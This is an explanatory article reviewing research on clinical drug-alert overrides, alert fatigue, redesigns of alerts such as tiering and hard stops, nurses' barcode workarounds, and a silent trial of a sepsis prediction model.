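In the study at Brigham and Women's, the patient received the drug in 1,636 of the 2,448 cases. Reviewers who did not know how the pharmacists had judged the override then found 56 injuries that the drug could have caused. The rate was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an injury were about six times as high when the override was inappropriate (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

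This is good evidence that some of the alerts clinicians dismiss are valid. The size of the difference is less certain. All but four of the injuries could have had another cause, such as the patient's illness. In 36 cases the injury was a long QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical rhythm that can lead to cardiac arrest but often doesn't. Other studies might not have counted it as an injury. The criteria for judging overrides also included the patient's QT interval before treatment. A patient who started with a long interval was therefore probably more likely both to have the override marked as wrong and to cross the threshold for injury. That overlap could explain part of the sixfold difference.

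In one life-threatening case, a patient who arrived with a long QT interval received a combination of drugs that the software had warned about, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers considered the drugs a possible cause.

PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarizes an earlier study that looked back at more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The study identified seven drug injuries, which were also more likely after mistaken overrides. In both studies, most mistaken overrides led to no detected injury. However, intensive care staff watch their patients closely and may catch problems that would go unnoticed on a general ward or at home.

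### The alerts that clinicians should have followed

The share of appropriate overrides has the same weakness as the override rate. In the example with 1% dangerous orders, a doctor who dismissed all 107 alerts unread would be right 99 times. Reviewers would therefore judge 93% of the overrides appropriate, even though the doctor had missed all eight dangerous orders that the software caught.

A more useful measure is the share of alerts worth following that clinicians overrode. Poly and colleagues give enough detail about the teaching hospital for a rough estimate. Of every 100 allergy alerts there, clinicians overrode 82 and accepted 18. About 3 of the overrides were wrong. If all 18 acceptances were right, 21 alerts were worth following and clinicians overrode 3 of them, or 14%.

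Out of every 100 interaction alerts, clinicians overrode 68 and accepted 32. About 26 of the overrides were wrong. If all 32 acceptances were right, clinicians should have followed about 58 alerts but overrode 26 of them, or 45%.

Clinicians overrode about three times as large a share of the valid interaction alerts as of the valid allergy alerts, even though their overall override rate was higher for allergy alerts. Both shares are minimums, because the reviewers judged only the overrides and every accepted alert was counted as valid. If clinicians accepted some alerts by mistake, there were fewer valid alerts, and they overrode a larger share of them.

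### Overload or desensitization?

Alert fatigue is only one of the reasons a clinician can wrongly dismiss an alert. Others include not knowing about the risk and disagreeing with the guideline. The Dutch researcher van der Sijs, quoted in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, describes alert fatigue as a mental state brought on by alerts that take too much time and energy.

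Ancker and colleagues separate two ways alert fatigue could arise. In cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, and uninformative alerts make the sorting harder. In desensitization, an alert loses its effect because the clinician has seen it so many times. Removing uninformative alerts should help with overload, while retiring an old alert or changing how it looks should help with desensitization.

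The two mechanisms also predict different patterns in the records. If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept a smaller share of alerts when they have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. If desensitization is the cause, acceptance of a newly introduced alert should start high and then fall.

Ancker and colleagues looked for both patterns among 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for things like vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. There were too many to check by hand for which were informative, so the researchers counted repeats, where the same clinician saw the same alert for the same patient within a year, assuming that a repeat seldom contains anything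 new.

Acceptance of reminders fell by a relative 30% for each additional reminder per visit. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders, so one more per visit would correspond to a rate of about 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The numbers of patients and visits per year made no difference. The association with patients' complexity narrowly lost statistical significance after adjustment for other factors (P=0.06).

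One study tested for desensitization by following six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance started high and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

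These results favor overload, but less strongly than they may seem to. The study compares different clinicians, so it doesn't show what happens when the same clinician starts to receive more reminders. Ignoring reminders could also be the cause, rather than the result, of more repeats and more reminders per visit. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a blood test, the test remains undone and the reminder is likely to return at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were also more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured feature of these clinicians' patients is responsible.

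The lack of a workload effect is also weak evidence, because visits per year measure how much somebody works, not how rushed they are. A part-time doctor with ten minutes per patient can have fewer visits than a full-time colleague with twenty. The test of desensitization covers only six new reminders, introduced to people who were already receiving thousands a year and may have long been used to reminders in general.

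The drug alerts add little evidence about fatigue, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall. They do show how repeats inflate the override rate. Nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats, and a clinician who had overridden an alert once overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. A doctor's single decision that a patient can safely take two drugs together may therefore count as several overrides.

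Ancker and colleagues cite other studies that offer evidence for overload. In a chart review of warfarin interaction alerts, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is a closer test than most because it specifically concerns mistaken overrides. In a randomized trial of public health messages sent to clinicians, each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's topic by 41%. However, the 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses* examines how doctors' responses to a depression-screening alert changed as competing alerts arrived.

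### Declining responses to a trial-recruitment alert

The best evidence for desensitization comes from an alert that had nothing to do with safety. Embi and Leonard, in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), followed 178 doctors whose record system alerted them when a patient might qualify for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell significantly over 36 weeks, although it was still between 30% and 40% at the end. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, it began at about 50% and fell by 2.7% every two weeks. (Ancker and colleagues give the fall as 2.7% per week, but at that pace the rate would have ended below 20%.)

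The doctors received 907 alerts over eight months, or about five each, far fewer than the thousands of reminders a year in New York. If five alerts were enough to tire a doctor, it would be odd that Ancker and colleagues found no similar decline. The doctors may have lost interest in the trial, or learned that most of the patients flagged did not want to join or did not qualify. Responding to a recruitment alert is also more a favor to researchers than a way to protect the patient in the room, so a warning about a dangerous drug might hold attention for longer. The study shows that responses to an alert can decline with time, but it doesn't establish whether repetition is the reason.

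### What junior doctors describe

Click records can't show what a doctor was thinking. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025 for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*.

The doctors said they sometimes failed to notice an alert. Sometimes they recognized it by its title or color and dismissed it without reading the rest, which one doctor compared to playing "whack-a-mole". At other times they read the alert and had to work out what it meant and what to do about it. Only this last experience consistently felt like fatigue. Many doctors regarded quick dismissal as an efficient habit, even though it could make them miss something. Some alerts they dismissed quickly were still useful as prompts.

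Their accounts support both mechanisms that Ancker and colleagues contrasted. Several doctors described becoming desensitized. One said an error had made doctors pay attention again for a while, until complacency returned. But the doctors rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. They complained about alerts that were irrelevant or repetitive, or that arrived several at a time, and some said the problem came in waves when the hospital was busy. The New York study's count of visits could not measure this time pressure.

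The interviews also suggest a cause other than overload or repeated exposure. New doctors learned which alerts to ignore by watching their colleagues click through them, so they could start dismissing an alert in their first week on the job. Alerts sent to a whole team had a different problem, because each member could assume that somebody else would deal with them.

Interviews with twenty volunteers can't show how common any of this is, and people are not always good at explaining their own habits. But the interviews do show that a quick dismissal can come from inattention, skilled recognition or a wish to avoid more effort. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times are not enough to measure fatigue, and recommend asking clinicians directly as well.

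### Nobody has an agreed measure of fatigue

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, set out to compare how researchers decide whether alert fatigue is present. They searched for systematic reviews, expecting these to contain standard definitions. Only one of the 22 reviews they found had an operational definition, a rule for identifying fatigue from data, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reviews reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

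When a paper reports that an intervention reduced alert fatigue, it often means that the number of alerts or the override rate fell. Either can fall even if clinicians pay no more attention to alerts than before.

Ray and colleagues suggest using ordinary override data to check for fatigue. A clinician too fatigued to tell alerts apart should override every type at a similar rate. If the rates differ widely, the clinician is still distinguishing between alerts, perhaps wrongly. Their example is the outpatient study in the table above, in which interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Clinicians there may have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular. If so, explaining that danger more clearly might do more good than showing fewer alerts.

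The intensive care study is a more extreme example, with clinicians overriding 97% of the kidney and dose alerts but only 2% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Clinicians who had stopped reading alerts altogether could not have produced that difference. However, comparing override rates can't rule out fatigue with one particular kind of alert, and the Australian doctors said fatigue usually developed this way.

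As a fuller measure, Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. An appropriate response can be either an acceptance or an override, so dismissing a false alert doesn't count against a clinician. This measure is clearly better than the override rate. In the example with 1,000 orders, it would distinguish the perfect doctor from the one who accepts alerts at random, but the difference would be small when nearly all the alerts are false. Even a doctor who dismissed every alert would respond appropriately to 93% of them. It would be better to track responses to valid alerts separately.

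Ray and colleagues call their proposal hypothetical and say it needs testing. It assumes fatigue takes time to build up. If a hospital turns on badly tuned alerts, overload could begin that day, and the baseline would already be low, so no fall would follow. The same would happen if new doctors had already learned from colleagues to dismiss alerts. A monthly average might also hide fatigue that comes and goes with busy night shifts.

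### Using override rates at a gate

Software records override rates automatically, which makes them a convenient criterion for moving to the next stage, but the rate depends partly on how common dangerous orders are. Suppose a hospital tries an alert on a ward where 5% of orders are dangerous, and requires an override rate below 80% before the alert can spread. If doctors there judge every alert correctly and override 70% of them, the alert passes. On the next ward, only 1% of orders are dangerous. Equally good doctors using the same software override 93% of alerts, so the alert fails.

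The failure would point to a real problem, since 99 false alerts for every 8 correct ones is too many. But managers who blamed fatigue or carelessness might retrain the doctors or make the alert harder to dismiss, and neither would improve the PPV. A low override rate doesn't guarantee safety, because it can mean that the alerts are good or that clinicians have developed automation bias.

A better measure is the share of valid alerts that clinicians dismissed. To estimate it, reviewers need a random sample of all alerts, including the accepted ones, and criteria they wrote before looking at the results. With 100 valid alerts, a miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Finding 100 valid alerts means reviewing about 340 alerts when the PPV is 30%, but more than 1,300 when it is 7.5%. That is a lot of reading, but feasible for a large hospital. Leuven's pharmacists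 checked 14,320 overrides in two years as part of a service that takes half of one full-time job, although their check was probably quicker than a full chart review.

Override rates are still useful for noticing change. If clinicians on one ward have overridden an alert 70% of the time for months and the rate jumps to 90%, something has changed, such as the drug database or the mix of patients. The hospital can then review a sample of the alerts to find the cause. It should count repeats of the same alert for the same patient once, so that a few long-stay patients don't distort the rate.

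A hospital should also monitor how clinicians respond to its existing alerts. If the New York result reflects cause and effect, each extra reminder per visit makes clinicians less likely to act on the others. A new sepsis alert could then meet all its targets while doctors missed more warnings about warfarin, and a hospital that reviewed only the sepsis alert would still approve it.

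## What happens when alerts are made fewer, or harder to dismiss?

Hospitals have tried two remedies for alerts that clinicians ignore: showing fewer alerts, in the hope that clinicians will read the rest, and making alerts harder to dismiss. Most studies of either remedy judge it by the acceptance rate, which depends a good deal on how researchers calculate it.

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles and found two ways of measuring how often doctors accept alerts. Some researchers count only clicks in the alert window. Others also search the chart for later changes, because a doctor may dismiss a warning about a dose and then lower the dose anyway. That search also picks up changes the doctor would have made without the alert. Three studies used both methods. Acceptance was 26% by clicks and 41%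 by chart in one, 40% and 66% in another, and 18% and 47% in the third. One remedy can therefore look twice as effective as another only because its researchers searched the charts.

### Ranking alerts by severity

Tiering makes alerts look or behave differently according to how dangerous the drug interaction is. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose order-entry systems used the same service to check for interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital that showed every alert in the same way.

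The most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers were hard stops, which clinicians could not override, so compliance did not depend on persuading them. The middle tier is a fairer test because clinicians at both hospitals could override those alerts. They accepted 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the one without. The difference is still large, but the hospitals also had different staff and ordering screens.

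Later evidence is mixed. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling, 2022) describes an analysis of 50,788 interaction alerts in which the odds of acceptance rose with severity (odds ratio 1.74). But Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. Hussain and colleagues, whose review excluded hard stops, found no clear benefit from tiering.

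Tiering can keep every warning, so its risk depends on whether the severity labels are right. Doctors will probably miss more of the alerts in the lowest tier, particularly if these no longer interrupt them. Hospitals usually buy the labels as part of a commercial drug database, and clinicians don't always agree with the ratings. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) cites a study that found no correlation between an alert's official severity and the number of clinicians who thought the hospital could safely turn it off.

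### Switching alerts off

The same paper reports what happened when a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, Johns Hopkins Bayview, turned off a whole class of alerts. In January 2014 it stopped showing interactions that its database rated "intermediate" and kept those rated "severe". The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. For orders with only one alert, where the researchers could tell what the clinician was responding to, the results for interaction alerts were:

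| | Five months before | Five months after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction alerts shown | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Alerts accepted | 398 | 175 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but the number of accepted alerts fell by more than half. Clinicians may not have become more attentive, because the figures would look the same if they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones. The researchers could not separate the two kinds of alert in the earlier period, and acknowledge that the acceptance rate for severe alerts might not have changed.

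The downside was that clinicians cancelled roughly 220 fewer orders in five months. Some of those cancellations may have been unnecessary, and some clinicians may have re-entered the same order a minute later, which would not appear in the data. The study did not measure drug injuries, so it cannot show how many of the lost warnings would have prevented one.

The hospital had also hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to its other alerts, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. This is some evidence against the theory that overload causes overrides. However, clinicians still saw an alert on about one order in six, so the reduction may have been too small to relieve the overload.

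An alert that everyone overrides can still be useful. A doctor warned about a drug interaction may keep both drugs but order an extra blood test, and removing the alert would remove that benefit. The benefit is probably smaller than doctors' stated reasons suggest, since Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases where the prescriber had promised it. They also illustrate the danger of losing an alarm with a 1997 plane crash, before which air traffic controllers had disabled a minimum-altitude alarm because it so often went off needlessly.

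The best evidence for showing fewer alerts is the Dutch intensive care trial by Bakker and colleagues, which kept only the alerts that mattered in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients in nine units, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5 to 18%). Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reports that patients also spent less time in intensive care. However, four of the nine units had no drug interaction alerts before the trial, so the result combines the effect of shortening the list in five units with the effect of introducing alerts in the other four.

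Suppressing repeats looks like a safer way to reduce alerts. The New York clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study almost never accepted a drug alert they had already overridden, so hiding repeats would have lost about one acceptance for every thousand alerts hidden. That estimate applies only when the same clinician has already seen the same alert for the same patient. The loss could be much larger if the software also hid the alert from a colleague, or after the patient's kidney function had worsened.

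Some alerts only need repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that prompts doctors to verify a patient's home medications and fires if they open the form before the pharmacist has finished with it. A similar alert, meant for admissions, fires by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record. Correcting the trigger removes these interruptions, and clinicians who need the warning still get it.

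### Showing a warning without interrupting

A hospital can also keep a warning on the screen without interrupting the clinician. The University of Iowa did this with an alert about patients who had at least two drugs on hold for more than 48 hours. According to *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025), clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 in six months to 305. The median hold lasted 81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 hours after it, a difference that chance could explain (P=0.22), and staff did not report more safety incidents involving held drugs. Almost nobody used the quieter alert, but switching to it made no detectable difference because the pop-up hadn't been working either.

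A passive prompt can reduce prescribing errors compared with no warning. In *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026) randomly assigned about 1,700 doctors in India to see or not see a line of text, which they could ignore, whenever a prescription contained a major drug interaction. Across 2.81 million prescriptions, doctors assigned to see the prompt made 8.6% fewer interaction errors. At first they mostly removed drugs the software had flagged. Within days they also began to avoid dangerous pairs before any prompt appeared, including pairs it had never shown them.

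Doctors saw as many patients as before, and patients returned no more often. Doctors still made more than nine in ten of the expected errors. The estimate of about 134 lives saved a year is a projection from the fall in errors. One of the three authors works for HealthPlix, which makes the record system. More importantly, doctors in the control group saw no warnings, so the trial can't show whether a passive prompt works better than a pop-up.

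### Sending alerts to pharmacists

In Hussain and colleagues' review, changing how alerts reached prescribers was the only change that seemed to increase acceptance. Among the 22 studies that searched charts, prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice in pop-ups and 61.6% of the advice that reached them in other ways. Four of the seven alternatives to pop-ups sent alerts about problems such as antibiotic choice and kidney dosing to pharmacists, who then advised the doctor.

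Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists are more polite than pop-ups and that they filter out irrelevant advice. Filtering would account for part of the gain, because doctors accept a larger share of alerts when the irrelevant ones are removed. There were also only four studies, and their alerts may already have been better than the average interaction warning.

A pharmacist can discard a valid alert, or reach the doctor after a patient's first dose. Reviewing alerts also takes time. *Efficiency of computerized clinical decision support systems* (2024) surveyed 42 hospital pharmacies, where judging alerts took a median of two hours a day for pharmacists and six for pharmacy technicians. Efficiency, the study's measure of how useful the alerts were, was only 1.8% for alerts from the national drug database and 13.4% for more specific clinical rules. Sending poor alerts to the pharmacy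 relieves doctors, but pharmacists may tire of them instead.

### Adding facts about the patient

Bittmann and colleagues describe a randomized trial in primary care that added the patient's latest laboratory values to some alerts. Doctors who saw these values accepted fewer alerts than doctors who saw the plain warning. The trial covered 2,140 alerts about drug pairs that can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

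This isn't necessarily a bad result. Duke, Li and Dexter, who ran the trial, found the drop among patients with normal values, for whom a doctor could reasonably decide to go ahead despite the alert. Disappointingly, doctors accepted the alert no more often for patients with abnormal values, even though it included the evidence of danger.

The software could instead use such facts to decide whether to show an alert. Bittmann and colleagues describe a hospital where acceptance at the point of prescribing quadrupled (relative risk 4.02) after it tailored its alerts this way. But the hospital also introduced tiers, improved the display and changed how far apart two drugs could be and still trigger an alert, so the effect of tailoring alone is unknown. A narrower rule can also miss patients. The Baltimore paper cites a study of drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm, in which limiting alerts to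 the obviously risky drugs would have identified less than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous arrhythmia, without making the remaining alerts more accurate.

### Filtering with machine learning

Machine learning could, in principle, weigh many such facts together. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a 2024 review, found only ten studies that tried this in hospitals. Hospitals had put the alerts into practice in only two of those studies.

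Clicks are the most plentiful data for training a filter, but a filter trained on them learns to hide the alerts clinicians dismiss, including those they dismiss wrongly. At the teaching hospital in Poly and colleagues' review, a filter that predicted clicks perfectly would hide the 68 of every 100 interaction alerts that clinicians overrode. The acceptance rate would rise to 100%, but about 26 of the 68 hidden alerts would be valid warnings.

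Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in two ways in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*. They trained their model on pharmacists' interventions in 75,200 orders for anticoagulants, and they sent every order that broke a written rule to the pharmacist, so the model could only add others. At the Korean hospital that developed the system, it flagged 88 of 466 orders, and pharmacists considered 86.4% of the alerts useful. At a second hospital, which used the same software without retuning, it flagged almost a third of orders, and pharmacists considered only 26.5% of the alerts useful. Most of the alerts there were still technically correct, but they didn't lead to anything the pharmacists needed to do.

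The pharmacists reviewed every order, including those with no alert, and found no errors that the system had missed. Reviewing every order is the right way to look for missed warnings, but the first hospital's test contained only 12 errors, so a system that misses one error in ten would still catch all 12 more than a quarter of the time.

*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested MedGuard, a system that alerts much less often, on 438,596 prescriptions. It raised an alert on 2.28% of them, and clinicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts, far above the usual rate for interaction warnings. But in some of those cases, clinicians added a missing diagnosis to the record and left the drugs unchanged. The study had no comparison group, and the acceptance rate does not show how many dangerous prescriptions the system missed.

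Few studies of these remedies looked at what happened to patients:

| Change | Study | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity tiers | Paterno and colleagues | Responses to alerts |
| Intermediate alerts switched off | *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* | Responses to alerts |
| Only high-risk alerts in intensive care | Bakker and colleagues | Drug combinations given, length of stay |
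| Pop-up made passive | *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* | Clicks, length of holds, incident reports |
| Passive prompt added | Shao and colleagues | Interactions prescribed, return visits |
| Rules with machine learning | Jeong and colleagues | Pharmacists' judgments of alerts and orders |
| Machine-learning alerts | *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* | Acceptance, changes to diagnoses and prescriptions |

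### A hard stop in Philadelphia

Making an alert more tedious to dismiss doesn't achieve much by itself. Doctors at Leuven had to type a reason and enter a password, but they still overrode most alerts. Shao and colleagues note that doctors often leave the reason blank or type something arbitrary.

In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues went further. They chose warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair from the example at the start, because their interaction is one of the few that clearly matter. They randomly assigned 1,981 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. The control group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, a call from a pharmacist. In the other group, a window told clinicians that the order could not go through.

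Strom's team called this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it in two ways. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could state in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or they could bypass the computer and telephone the pharmacist.

Clinicians gave the desired response to an alert if they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. They did so for 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group, where the software recorded the alert without blocking the order. Few changes to an alert have affected prescribing this much. The ten-minute limit probably exaggerated the effect, since a pharmacist's call could easily come later than that.

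Four patients in the hard-stop group had their treatment delayed, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. The trial ended in February 2007, after six of its planned seven months. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

If clinicians who saw the hard stop had dropped orders at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194. They dropped 111, or 85 more. There was one known delay for roughly every 21 extra orders the alert stopped. The trial did not establish how many of those 85 patients would have bled, so it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the delays.

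The main measure also did not distinguish prevented errors from denied treatments. If a patient needed the antibiotic and the doctor gave up on ordering it, the software still recorded the desired response. Anyone who looked only at compliance would have seen a great success and might have extended the hard stop to other drugs.

### The rule that ended the trial

The investigators found the delays because they were looking for them. According to Penn Medicine, the ethics board at first rejected the trial because the hard stop seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The board then allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitor it and end it early if participants were being harmed.

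The delays occurred in the group with the hard stop, not in the control group the board had worried about. The condition worked because it applied to harm in either group. A rule that covered only the expected danger, such as bleeding among control patients, would have missed the delays. The condition also required someone to follow individual patients, which matters because pooled totals can hide harm, as they did in the Yale kidney-alert trial.

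Agreeing on the rule beforehand mattered too. By February 2007, compliance had improved fourfold and the trial had only a few weeks left. Without a prior commitment, the investigators could easily have decided that the improvement justified four delays, especially as all four patients were unharmed.

However, the rule was vague about whether a delay without injury counted as getting hurt, so somebody had to decide during the trial. A stricter rule might have set the longest acceptable delay for an urgent drug and the number of longer delays that would end the trial. Stopping a trial early also leaves less evidence about rare benefits, such as prevented bleeding. Here the loss was small, because the trial was nearly over and 194 blocked orders could not have shown much about bleeding anyway.

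The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some of them for good reason.

### What people do when software blocks them

In Philadelphia, a doctor who hit the hard stop could phone a pharmacist, as the hospital had planned. Where there is no approved way past a hard stop, clinicians usually find a workaround, because the patient still needs the drug. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites research that described 42 types of workaround in the use of order-entry systems alone.

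Many workarounds begin with software that fits the work badly. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) used surveys, interviews and observation of staff to identify 22 ways in which a large teaching hospital's order-entry system made errors more likely. For example, the screen listed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and doctors took these as a guide to the usual dose. One patient's drugs could fill as many as 20 screens. To change a dose, a doctor had to enter the new order and cancel the old one separately, and a patient could get both if the doctor forgot to cancel. The study covered one hospital with one aging product. It did not count injured patients or compare the software with paper, so it doesn't show that order entry causes more errors than it prevents.

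Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied barcode checks at five hospitals. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and the software checks whether the drug, dose and patient match. The researchers found 15 types of workaround. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts, doorframes or their own belts and scanned those instead. Others scanned drugs for several patients in advance and took them from room to room on one cart, so a patient could be given another patient's drugs.

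They also traced 31 causes, most of them mundane. Wristbands were wet, chewed or missing. Drug labels were torn or smudged, some drugs had no barcode, batteries died and the wireless signal dropped out. A nurse with a working scanner and a readable wristband has much less reason to keep a spare barcode on the cart. Many of these problems have lasted. The 2025 review *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists unusable barcodes, missing devices, poor network connections and procedures that do not fit the nurse's work.

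### Breach or evidence of bad design?

A hospital can treat a workaround as a breach of safety, because a nurse who scans a copy of the barcode on the cart bypasses the check meant to catch a wrong drug before it reaches the patient. Van der Veen and colleagues (2018) found support for this view in four Dutch hospitals, where the odds of an error in giving a drug were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround. Most of the errors were missed doses, though, and a hectic shift could cause both. The threefold difference therefore doesn't show how much banning workarounds would reduce errors.

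The hospital can also treat the workaround as evidence of a bad design. If nearly every nurse on a ward scans a copy, something is probably wrong with the wristbands or the scanners. If only one nurse in thirty does it, the hospital has more reason to talk to that nurse. Dismissed alerts can also reveal underlying problems. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) reports that researchers who used machine learning to study dismissals found problems with workflow, training and staffing that no change to the alert would fix.

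Both views can be right, since the copied barcode puts patients at risk and the chewed wristband explains why the nurse uses it. If a hospital forbids the copy without replacing the wristband, the nurse has to give the drug late, record it by hand or find a less visible workaround. If it allows the copy until better wristbands arrive, the scan doesn't confirm who is getting the drug. The sensible order is to supply wristbands that scan, provide an approved procedure for when they fail, and then enforce the rule. If nurses keep using copies after that, poor design was not the main cause.

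### What the logs miss

When a nurse scans a patient's barcode taped to a cart, the software records that the nurse has identified the right patient, so its logs don't show the workaround. Koppel and his colleagues could use logs to count overrides, which happen inside the system, and found that nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the drugs they charted. But they had to walk around the wards to find barcodes on doorframes.

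*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* uses data that researchers collected in the Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016 through disguised observation. In this method, observers watch people work without revealing exactly what they are recording. Nurses would probably use fewer workarounds if they knew someone was counting them.

Watching nurses isn't always enough to identify a workaround, because the same behavior can have different causes. The review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* counted skipping the wristband check as a workaround when nurses did it because the check took too long. A nurse who forgot the check would look the same to an observer. So the observer, preferably someone with no reason to fear the answer, also has to ask the nurse why.

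Observation is slow and covers only a few shifts, whereas the logs cover every dose. The logs are most useful for deciding where to send an observer. If they show one nurse scanning the wristbands of four patients in different rooms within a minute, those wristbands are probably not on the patients.

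## What can be learned before clinicians see a model's output?

A silent trial lets a hospital count a new alert's false alarms before any nurse has to dismiss one. Sepsis models are a good test of the method because hundreds of US hospitals use them and researchers have studied them both in silent trials and in live use.

### Nine hospitals and no alerts

In 2024 Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston, ran a silent trial of a sepsis model from the EHR vendor Epic before considering whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Staff first matched the model's inputs to the fields in their records, trained the model on about 250,000 earlier hospital visits, and then froze it. From mid-March to the end of August, the model gave every adult patient in nine hospitals a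 score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The EHR stored the scores, and no clinician saw them.

Next, the researchers had to determine which patients developed sepsis, and when. No single test shows this, so they applied three definitions to the records of 198,494 visits. Under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. The figure was 2.0% under the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance, and 1.2% under one based on Medicare's quality measure.

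The researchers could then calculate how well the model separated patients with sepsis from the rest. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the Medicare definition and 0.85 under the CDC's. The model and the patients were the same each time, so a hospital should choose its definition before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose the one that gives the highest AUROC.

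Calibration is a separate measure of whether scores match actual risk, so that a score of 60 means a 60% risk. This model was not well calibrated. Even at the highest scores, which few patients reached, fewer than half of the patients flagged had sepsis.

To estimate timing and alert volume, the hospital has to pick a threshold. At a score of 9, which balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would have caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. But for a quarter of them, the warning would have come less than an hour ahead. About one visit in five reached the threshold, or roughly 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals. About 29 of those patients would have sepsis, and the model would miss six other patients with sepsis each day.

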